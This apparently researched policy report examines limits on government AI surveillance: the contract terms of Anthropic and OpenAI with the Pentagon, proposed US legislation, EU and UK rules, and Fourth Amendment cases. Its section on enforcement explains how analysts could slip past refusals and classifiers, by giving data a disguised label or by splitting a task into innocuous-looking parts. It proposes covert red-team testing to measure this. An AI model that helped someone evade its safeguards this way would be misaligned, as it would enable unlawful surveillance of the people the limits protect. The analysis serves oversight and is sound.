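**An American's name in foreign intelligence data.** An analyst searches messages collected from foreign targets for everything involving a particular American professor.

Anthropic's limit is weak when an analyst searches messages the NSA has already collected for one professor's name. Its government terms allow the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, and searching for one name isn't mass surveillance. Searching for 50,000 names might be, but the public wording sets no threshold. OpenAI's March terms look stricter because the analyst chose the professor deliberately. The Pentagon could reply that the surveillance happened earlier, when the NSA collected the messages, and that FISA allows some searches of this kind. OpenAI's contract excludes the NSA, one obvious user, and doesn't cover the FBI, which has run millions of searches for Americans'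 information.

A military base's security office uses an AI model to read every public post that mentions the base and flag possible threats.

Under Anthropic's ordinary rules, whether the project is allowed depends on when reading posts becomes tracking a person. Counting angry posts is aggregated analysis, while following one author's posts for a month is monitoring someone's online activities. Anthropic's Pentagon restriction may cover the whole project because of the number of people involved, or none of it because the posts are public. OpenAI's February limit protected only "private information", so it did little to protect public posts. Under OpenAI's March wording, screening could count as deliberate monitoring, and the Pentagon would find that harder to deny if the office bought the posts from a monitoring company instead of collecting them itself.

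OpenAI's amended wording is the clearest on the case that caused most of the controversy, but neither company's published terms settle the other two cases.

Benjamin Wittes, who edits the national-security law site Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but objects in *The Situation* (2026) that "mass surveillance" is vague, because it has no technical meaning in American surveillance law and covers both legal and illegal activities. He gives the lawful example of filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon's doors and comparing their faces with those of known terrorists, whereas targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". He also asks whether Anthropic objects only to collecting data or also to analyzing it, since a broad ban on analysis could cover studies of vaccination records or of where Americans live in an area the military might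 bomb.

Wittes proposes that Anthropic ban covert bulk acquisition of Americans' data without a warrant or similar legal process, whether or not the acquisition is lawful, but not restrict analysis. He considers another rule, which would allow only communications surveillance that Congress has specifically authorized, but rejects it as too narrow because it would not cover satellite images, bank transactions or medical records. That rule would permit the use of Claude for surveillance under Section 702, which targets individual foreigners abroad, but not under Executive Order 12333, the president's main order on intelligence work.

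Limiting the ban to surveillance as Wittes defines it would be clearer, but it would give up most of what Amodei wants to protect. The government can buy a location database without Claude. It would use Claude to search the database, which Wittes' definition doesn't count as surveillance. A better fix would keep analysis in the ban and specify which results are forbidden, such as a file on a named American whom nobody suspects of anything, or a list of people who attended a lawful protest. Analysis that produces vaccination statistics would still be allowed.

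Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers cover the analysis of previously collected data. The company has not publicly explained how far its restriction for the Pentagon extends to such analysis.

### Who would notice a violation

A contract term is useful only if someone can find out when the customer breaks it. AI companies enforce their terms in several ways, and each has gaps.

Training a model to refuse certain requests is the cheapest limit an AI company can set, and it works even when the company can't see the conversation. But the model has only the information that the user and the connected software give it. If an analyst pastes in a table of coordinates labeled "vehicle survey", there may be no sign that the coordinates came from protesters' phones. An analyst can also split a job into parts that each look harmless.

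The customer may also want fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, citing records obtained through a lawsuit by The Intercept. OpenAI answered that the phrase was not in the final signed version, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). The request isn't necessarily sinister, because a model that refuses to summarize a report about a bombing is no use to a military analyst. A low overall refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about surveillance, and one would need the rate for forbidden requests in particular.

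Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and flag or block certain content. OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers on the Pentagon's system, which would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier can detect a request for the home addresses of people at a rally, but it will have more trouble determining whether a judge approved the search or whether the people are Americans, because the request may not include that information.

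OpenAI also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government on site, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They could notice things that software misses, such as a new connection between the model and a purchased database. An engineer who found a violation in a classified program could not simply publish it, and OpenAI hasn't said what cleared staff may report to colleagues without clearances, how many there will be or which projects they can see.

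OpenAI's published account doesn't mention a right to audit the Pentagon's use by examining logs and questioning staff afterward. This is a serious omission, because an audit could establish where the data came from and what analysts did with the results. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract as a last resort if the Pentagon broke its terms.

How well a company can enforce its limits depends on where the model runs. Anthropic showed in court that it can't see or change what Claude does on classified networks. Even an update needs approval from the government and its cloud provider, according to a court statement quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic therefore relies on the Pentagon to keep its word and on Claude to refuse prohibited requests. Its Usage Policy says that a safeguards team detects violations and can suspend customers, but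 the team can't detect violations in conversations it can't see.

OpenAI criticizes other companies for relying mainly on usage policies and says its own arrangement is more enforceable. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on military devices, and keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. If the company can see and block requests on classified systems, its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

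But the Pentagon said it feared that control in Anthropic's hands. A supplier that can block a forbidden search can also block a permitted one by mistake. Anthropic defended itself in court by showing that it couldn't block searches, which also showed that it had little means of enforcing its own restriction. OpenAI kept more of that power and received a contract. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or it may expect OpenAI never to use the power against it.

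OpenAI's control may have shrunk since then. President Trump's June memo requires suppliers to get approval before they weaken or change a model that troops rely on. If that includes the classifiers that check how the Pentagon uses the model, OpenAI could need the Pentagon's permission to tighten them.

It has also become riskier for an AI company to end a government contract. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet the D.C. Circuit has since upheld one such designation. A company that catches the Pentagon breaking a surveillance limit would have to weigh its principles against possible exclusion from military work.

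### Whether a company should decide

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's restrictions "not democratic". In his statement, Amodei left military decisions to the Pentagon and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology case by case. According to the complaint, the usage policy gives the company no power to oversee or second-guess the military. Wittes finds the restriction unclear but thinks that Anthropic was entitled to impose it and that the government should simply have bought something else.

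Civil-liberties groups defend Anthropic's restriction as a stopgap. ACLU and CDT (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI surveillance, and that Anthropic's push for strict limits is therefore important. EFF calls the company's position "entirely reasonable" while national-security law and court oversight remain as they are. This defense would be much weaker if Congress passed good rules.

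The democratic objection is stronger against company limits as a permanent arrangement than against one company's refusal. The people the limits protect have no say in them. A woman whose movements appear in a purchased database is not a party to either contract, can't vote out Anthropic's board and will probably never learn that an analyst broke the terms. Companies can also change the limits. Anthropic has already widened its exceptions for governments, and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days. OpenAI's change improved the protection, but another could weaken it just as quickly.

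OpenAI tries to answer the objection by combining company limits with government involvement. It says the only good path requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and it plans to join a Pentagon working group of AI labs, cloud providers and officials. Such a group could produce clearer rules than either side would write alone. But the members OpenAI lists are suppliers and their customer, and none of them represents the public whose data the Pentagon might search.

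Refusal by one supplier also has little practical effect if others will do the work. Within months, the Pentagon was moving its classified work away from Claude. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and if all of them insisted on the March wording and enforced it, the limit would be hard to avoid. Without that, Anthropic can't prevent mass surveillance by refusing. It can only keep its own product out of it, which may be reason enough for Anthropic to refuse but does much less for the people being watched.

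### What disclosure would show

Publishing the full contracts would settle some of these questions. OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and definitions elsewhere in a contract can change what those passages mean. Anthropic could publish the government addendum to its usage policy, with classified details removed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to get. Readers need to know at least how each contract defines "surveillance", whether the March wording applies to the agreement OpenAI and the Pentagon announced on 1 May, and whether the NSA exclusion is a binding term.

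Contracts can't show how analysts behave, but the Pentagon or the companies could publish yearly figures on how many requests the safeguards blocked as possible domestic surveillance, how many of those blocks were overridden, and how many exceptions the supplier granted. They could also list the kinds of databases connected to each model, without naming targets. A total of zero blocked requests could mean either that analysts obeyed the rules or that the filters missed every violation.

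A test could resolve that ambiguity. Independent testers with security clearances could send the deployed system realistic forbidden requests, including the protest case above, some stated openly and some disguised. They would also send similar-looking legitimate requests, such as a search for one suspect with a court order. Publishing the percentage of each kind that the system blocked would reveal little about military operations. If most of the disguised requests succeeded, the limits would depend on the Pentagon's good faith, whatever the contract said. If the system stopped most of them and let the legitimate requests through, the companies could show that their limits work without hindering the military.

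## The case for limits set by legislatures

A company that sets limits on surveillance can also loosen them. The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank) and members of Congress from both parties therefore want the limits written into statutes. A statute applies to every agency it names, whichever company supplies the software, and repealing it takes a public vote in the legislature.

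Pressure on Congress began before Anthropic's deadline had passed. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported on a letter from a coalition that included the student group Young Americans for Liberty. The coalition wrote that the real question was whether the government could use AI for mass surveillance "in violation of what existing law and the Constitution allow". But if existing law already forbids such surveillance, Congress mainly needs to enforce it, so the case for new statutes depends on the claim that much of this surveillance is legal.

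### Why agency policy doesn't settle it

The Pentagon responded that its own guidelines already prohibited AI mass surveillance, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. In their court brief, ACLU and CDT lawyers, including Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey, examined such policies. The Pentagon's 2016 intelligence manual lets staff deliberately collect publicly available information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function needs it. A 2024 framework from the Director of National Intelligence tells agencies to limit their collection of sensitive data "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as their mission allows. An official can therefore satisfy both rules by explaining what the data is for.

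Officials can also rewrite a policy without a vote. Hegseth's January memo changed the terms for every AI supplier in a day. The June presidential memo gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main policy on autonomous weapons, as Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes.

The brief also objects that the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers approved StellarWind, an NSA warrantless wiretapping program, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect they are under surveillance struggle to challenge it in court, because the government argues that they can't show anyone watched them or, if they can, that a trial would reveal state secrets.

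StellarWind is an awkward example for supporters of legislation, however, because FISA already required a judge's approval for most such wiretaps and government lawyers found a way around it. A new statute that only bans a practice could be evaded the same way. Legislation would also need to provide for enforcement by people outside the agency, for example through audits, notice to those affected and a right to sue without first proving a secret fact.

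The brief supports Anthropic but also gives a reason not to leave limits on surveillance to the company. Citing the New York Times, it notes that Anthropic apparently did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which civil-liberties groups want Congress to restrict.

### Banning purchases that avoid a warrant

The oldest of the current proposals, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, has little to do with AI. The bill's supporters say that if police need a judge's approval to demand records from a phone company, they shouldn't be able to avoid that requirement by buying the records from a data broker. Under the bill, the government could still get the records with a warrant. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

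In March 2026 the ban returned as Title II of a larger bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2026). Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it with Senator Mike Lee, a Republican. *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act* (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026) lists one more cosponsor from each party. Warren Davidson, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, introduced the House version. The Senate referred its version to the Judiciary Committee.

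The bill would also extend Section 702, the foreign-surveillance law, for four years with new restrictions. The intelligence agencies wanted the extension, which gave the sponsors some leverage. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) of the privacy group EPIC urged Congress to refuse any renewal until it had dealt with data brokers and incidental collection. But Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after Congress deadlocked, and Tech Policy Press reported that agencies were expected to continue surveillance under existing approvals until March 2027. Defenders of the surveillance are under less pressure to compromise if it continues despite the lapse.

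How much the ban would achieve depends on which agencies it covers. Lee's office says it would stop "the federal government" from buying Americans' data, while the heading in the bill refers to purchases by "Federal law enforcement". A ban that applied only to law enforcement would cover ICE and the FBI but could miss much of the Pentagon. The ACLU and CDT list the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and US Cyber Command among the buyers of "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. The version the House passed in 2024 covered both intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

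Even a broad ban on buying data would leave large gaps. It would not have affected the transfers of IRS and Medicaid records to immigration authorities, because no agency bought those records. It also would not limit how an agency uses software on data it already holds.

Congress has also considered milder rules. According to Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking site, a House intelligence bill includes sections on purging purchased data about U.S. persons that agencies collected incidentally, auditing what agencies spend on such data, and briefing Congress every quarter. The briefings would help Congress learn how much data the agencies buy but would not end the purchases.

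### The bills that followed the Anthropic dispute

On 17 March 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, kill with autonomous weapons without human authorization, or conduct domestic surveillance.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office describes the surveillance ban in the AI Guardrails Act in two ways. Its announcement (2026) refers to using AI "to spy on Americans", which could mean one American. Its summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), calls the prohibited use "domestic mass surveillance", the phrase that Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree on. BGR reports that the ban covers mass surveillance of individuals or groups. Congress could remove the ambiguity by defining the term, and its definition would be public, unlike one in a contract.

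Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democrat, followed on 2 June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. It would also require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses, including domestic surveillance, and tell Congress about them. An absolute ban would leave nothing to approve, so some surveillance would apparently continue under the bill. That may be sensible, since the military has to investigate spies in its own ranks, but it makes the approval procedure as important as the ban.

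Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly also wrote bills, Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Nearly all the sponsors were Democrats. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that some Republicans disliked how the administration had treated Anthropic, and that Senator Thom Tillis called it "sophomoric". Their disapproval does not mean they would vote to restrict the Pentagon.

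### The defense bill

Senate Democrats decided early that their best chance of setting limits was the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes one every year, usually in December, so a provision inside it doesn't need to pass on its own.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. Two days later, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office announced in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) that the draft contained her AI Guardrails Act and would ensure that "AI cannot be used to spy on the American people". But she had voted against the draft because of its cost and the war in Iran.

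Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, is more cautious. The text the panel approved mostly follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. It is much more detailed on weapons. It requires human supervision, manual shutdown, testing and a record of failures, and it bans outright letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

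Slotkin had told NOTUS that the surveillance language's inclusion in the committee's base text was a sign that both parties agreed. If they did, the vague wording may have made agreement easier. When she proposed amendments to stop the president from using troops to interfere in elections, committee Republicans defeated them on a party-line vote.

The House bill gives the Pentagon more discretion. Liang reports that it tells the department to update its own directive on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the same issues. Representative Valerie Foushee submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that listed AI surveillance among the risks of military AI, but it covered only surveillance activities that "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". Because the Pentagon believes purchased data falls outside the Fourth Amendment, its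 lawyers could read that wording as excluding the practice that caused the dispute.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44–12 in June, MeriTalk reported, but the full House passed it only narrowly, 216–212, on 22 July. The Senate's 50–46 vote on 14 July to take up its own version fell short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* (2026) explained in September that negotiators might combine the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. In that case, most senators would have no chance to amend the surveillance language.

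In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong AI rules in the final text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress had still not finished the bill by 17 November, when the columnist Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged it to pass the bill without provisions that might hurt the AI chip industry. The Senate's surveillance limit was therefore still a committee proposal that the House had not adopted as the last weeks of the year began.

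A separate intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 has also passed its Senate committee. It includes measures by Senator Mark Kelly on transparency in the intelligence agencies' use of AI, according to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union already has the kind of law American campaigners want, at least for one technology. Since February 2025, its AI Act has forbidden police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which mostly means cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist.

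The ban has three exceptions. Police may search for a missing person or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass a law permitting an exception before its police can use it, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. So police could scan a railway station for a kidnapped child, but they could not scan a demonstration to find out who attended.

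The word "real-time" leaves a gap, because looser rules apply if officers record the demonstration and search the footage the next day. The Act also excludes military, defense and national-security uses altogether, which is a bigger gap for anyone comparing Europe with the Pentagon dispute. Nothing in the Act would stop a European defense ministry from using a language model to search purchased phone location data.

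Hungary tested the ban almost immediately, in March 2025, when its parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at prohibited events, a category that soon included the Budapest Pride march. Attending was a petty offense punishable by a fine, far less serious than the crimes on the EU list. Rights groups said the law violated the AI Act. That depends partly on whether sending still images to a forensic institute for matching counts as "real-time". The march went ahead that June with a huge crowd, and police later said they would not penalize people for attending.

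### Britain's reliance on guidance

In England and Wales, by contrast, police use live face recognition widely without a statute written for it. They rely on their general powers, along with data-protection, equality and human-rights law.

The leading case concerned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face police cameras probably scanned while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The court objected to the rules rather than the technology itself, because they gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Police issued more detailed guidance and kept using the technology. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law, conceding that the existing framework was complicated.

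The British approach has produced useful figures. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts out of about 2,000, or roughly one in 200. That rate matters more to a person an officer stops than the much smaller share of all faces scanned. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but they are a good reason to keep recording false alerts. ICE has published nothing comparable for Mobile Fortify.

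### American states and cities

States and cities can restrict their own police and what data those police share, though they can't control what federal agencies do. Several have gone further than Congress. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its agencies from buying data, such as phone locations, that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain. New Hampshire requires police to delete a number-plate scan within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle, while Flock's default is to keep scans for 30 days. Maine prohibits most government use of face recognition and lets police request a search only in limited cases, mainly when they have probable cause to believe an unidentified person committed a serious crime.

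Errors in face recognition are one reason for legislatures to set limits. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a mistaken match.

Compliance has been poor in the cases that have become public. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin passed a similar ban in 2020. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans allowed face searches for suspects in violent crimes but not general surveillance. In 2025 the Post reported that a private camera network had been sending automatic face-match alerts to New Orleans officers' phones for two years. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests.

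Number-plate laws have had similar problems. California has barred its police from sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies since 2016. Its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025, alleging that its police shared the data with agencies in more than two dozen states. In Illinois, state officials found that Flock's pilot program had given Customs and Border Protection access to plate data that state law protects.

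These cases came to light because reporters, auditors or state lawyers went looking, so they don't show how common violations are. In most of them, police got the forbidden result through someone else's system. Police can easily get around a law that says officers may not "use" a tool by doing this, so a better law would also forbid them to request or accept the results.

### Aging laws, wide exceptions and lost arrests

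Opponents of legislation can point out that surveillance statutes become outdated. FISA defines electronic surveillance in terms of devices. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications companies may hand over but doesn't mention data brokers. A law about language models could look just as dated in ten years.

Supporters of new statutes can answer that Congress should forbid results, such as files on people under no suspicion, instead of regulating particular machines. But broad wording needs interpretation, and secret surveillance seldom reaches a court. Regular review helps, and the EU requires its Commission to reconsider the list of banned AI practices every year. American surveillance powers often have expiry dates, but the lapse of Section 702 shows that Congress may miss them. It would be safer to put an expiry date on the power to conduct surveillance than on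 the limits, because deadlock would then leave people with more protection.

A second worry is that exceptions will be used so broadly that the limits no longer restrict much. Almost any police force can describe a search as urgent or connected to terrorism, so it matters who approves the exception. Gillibrand's bill relies on senior Pentagon officials, with notice to Congress. Internal approval can restrain searches, as it did with the Defense Intelligence Agency's searches of American location data, but later officials could approve far more. The EU's requirement that an outside authority decide is stronger, and governments could test it by publishing how many requests these authorities received, how many they refused and how often police used the emergency route. If the authorities never refused a request, there would be good reason to suspect the exception was too easy to use.

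Police also argue that limits protect criminals, and they have some evidence. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 American cities and found that violent crime fell after police adopted face recognition, compared with cities that hadn't adopted it yet. Departments that buy such software may be improving in other ways at the same time, so the study can't prove that face recognition caused the fall, but it would be wrong to assume that bans do no harm. The Metropolitan Police could help to measure that harm by counting how many of its 962 arrests were for crimes on the EU's list. The other arrests, minus those of suspects whom officers would have found anyway, are roughly the ones London would lose under European rules.

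A warrant requirement hinders police less than a ban because they can still get the data when they have good grounds for suspicion. It does slow them down and, more importantly, stops them from searching for suspects among people they have no reason to suspect. The real disagreement is over whether losing the ability to do such searches is acceptable.

The Biden White House raised a different objection to the 2024 House bill, which was that it would restrict American agencies while foreign governments and private companies could go on buying the same data. That is a good argument for regulating the brokers too, and Congress partly accepted it that same month by banning them from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But it is a weaker argument for letting American agencies buy freely, because foreign spy agencies have no power to arrest people in the United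 States.

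## Does the Fourth Amendment already forbid it?

The Fourth Amendment protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It applies to every government agency, including the Pentagon and ICE, but only when the agency's conduct counts as a search or seizure. When it does, investigators looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must specify what officers may search. The Amendment doesn't limit surveillance that isn't a search or seizure, however many people the agency watches.

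Courts now give phone location records strong protection. They disagree about license plate readers, and they have barely considered whether it counts as a search when an agency analyzes data it already holds.

### What counts as a search

For a long time, a search under the Fourth Amendment meant a physical intrusion on someone's property. The Supreme Court held in 1928 that a wiretap wasn't a search, because agents had tapped the wires without entering the suspects' homes. It abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents recorded a gambler's calls with a microphone on the outside of a public phone booth. The Court reasoned that the Amendment "protects people, not places". Judges still use the test from a concurring opinion in that case, under which the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

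In the 1972 *Keith* case, named after the trial judge, the Court unanimously rejected the claim that the president could authorize domestic wiretaps for national security without a warrant. The Nixon administration's wiretaps, which the attorney general had approved without a judge, had picked up a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The justices feared that officials would treat political opponents as security threats. They left open what rules should apply to agents of foreign powers. *Keith* is still the best precedent against a national-security exception for watching Americans at home. But it concerned wiretaps, which are plainly searches, so it doesn't help someone whose data an agency obtains without a search.

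Two later cases left much of the data people give to companies without Fourth Amendment protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators got a suspect's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court found no search because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, now called the third-party doctrine, to the numbers a man dialed from his home phone. Government lawyers later used *Smith* to defend the NSA's collection of nearly everyone's phone records.

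The Court was at first just as permissive about tracking people's movements. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court ruled that this was not a search because anyone could have seen the car on the road. But it warned that different principles might apply to more sweeping surveillance.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search. Five relied on the fact that attaching the device was a trespass. One of those five and the other four justices reasoned that long-term tracking violates privacy even on public roads, because people had never expected the police to record every trip a car made.

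*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended that reasoning to records held by a company. Police had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a robbery suspect's cell-site records, which show the towers a phone has connected to. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records were far more revealing than dialed numbers and people don't really volunteer them. A phone creates them whenever it is in use, and modern life is difficult without one. The records also let police look back at the movements of people whom nobody had suspected at the time. The Court did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records.

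### The bank robbery and the geofence

That question reached the justices in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a gunman stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He had appeared to be talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant directed to Google. It covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union and had three steps:

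1. Google supplied anonymous location data for every user it found in the circle during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

The data came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had turned on. The data was much more precise than the records in *Carpenter*.

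| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Average locations per day | 101 | 720 |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 meters, and sometimes the floor of a building |
| Period at issue | Seven days | Two hours |
| How the records arise | Automatically, when a phone connects to a tower | The user turns on a service |

In *United States v. Chatrie* (2024), the Fourth Circuit found no search because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had shared it voluntarily. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, on 29 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons.

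The government wanted an exception for short periods. The police had received about 60 location points on Chatrie, one every two minutes for two hours, while a week at *Carpenter*'s rate would come to about 700. Kagan answered that a short record can still show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. She also said the Amendment applies however small the intrusion. The recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes, and an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A two-hour limit means even less when the police can choose any two hours from a record of everything.

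The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Location History, unlike cell-site records, is optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders use it. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn it on, and warns Android users that their devices won't "work correctly" without it. The prompt doesn't tell them how often Google will record their location, and almost everything on a smartphone requires some opt-in. She concluded that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

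That sentence could protect much more than location. Kagan compared Location History to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers and regard as their own. Chatbot conversations fit that description well, though the case did not involve a chatbot. TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law blog, predicts that the third-party doctrine will survive only in a very narrow form. But the Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so the police can still get bank records without a warrant.

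Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, found that result hard to defend. Card payments can reveal a person's psychiatrist, church and political donations as clearly as a phone's movements can, and living without a bank card is about as hard as living without a phone. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. The majority gave no rule for answering that question. Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine because the data covered two hours, centered on a public place and came from an optional service. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements, but said she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent arguing that the Court shouldn't have decided the question because the ruling was unlikely to change Chatrie's conviction.

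Gorsuch would replace the privacy test with a property test. Google's terms called the location data "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it one of the "effects" that the Amendment protects by name. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) notes that no other justice joined him, even though Chatrie's lawyer had argued almost entirely on property grounds.

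### When a geofence warrant is valid

Surveillance can count as a search and still be legal under the Fourth Amendment. The police had a warrant in *Chatrie*, and the Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list and gave no criteria. The officers had first asked for the wider data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The records for three of the nine users they settled on showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. A judge could fix this defect by approving each step separately.

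The first step raises a harder problem, because Google had to look through the records of everyone who used Location History to find the phones in a circle. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, concluded in another case that this made geofence warrants "general warrants", the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish. No judge could find probable cause for each of hundreds of millions of accounts, but if the search covers only the 19 phones that the police learned about, the police can argue that one of them probably belonged to the robber. Which accounts count as searched would also decide whether a judge could order an AI company to search all its users' chats for a topic.

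Google has since moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer these warrants. Kagan also left room for searches without a warrant in emergencies. Because the police in *Chatrie* compelled Google to produce the records, the decision doesn't settle whether an agency may buy similar ones.

### Combining harmless facts

Under the mosaic theory, the police can carry out a Fourth Amendment search by putting together facts that they were free to learn one at a time. An observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynecologist, but can guess that she is pregnant if she goes to a baby-supply store a few weeks later. The D.C. Circuit used roughly this example in 2010, when it ruled on the GPS tracking that later reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*. Much earlier, the government had used the same idea to argue that it shouldn't have to release harmless-looking documents,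 because foreign spies could piece them together.

The theory describes what many people fear about AI, but is hard to apply. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, pointed out in 2012 that judges would have to decide how many observations make a mosaic, over what period, and whether one agency's observations count toward another's. Officers need to know beforehand whether taking one more photograph will turn lawful watching into a search.

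*Chatrie* supports the mosaic theory's conclusion more than its method. Kagan was worried about what the police can learn from a complete record of someone's movements. But she criticized the government's proposed exception for requiring the same kind of line-drawing as the theory, asking whether a search would begin after two hours, six hours or a day. She avoided the problem by protecting all phone location records, regardless of amount. That rule is clear for phones, but it leaves uncertain whether a collection of records is protected when each one, like a photograph of a car on a public street, has no protection by itself.

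### Planes over Baltimore

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, came close to adopting the mosaic theory in 2021. The year before, a company working for the Baltimore police flew planes that photographed about 90 percent of the city every second, for up to twelve hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot away from a crime scene, or backward in time to where it had come from, and then use street cameras and number-plate readers to identify the person.

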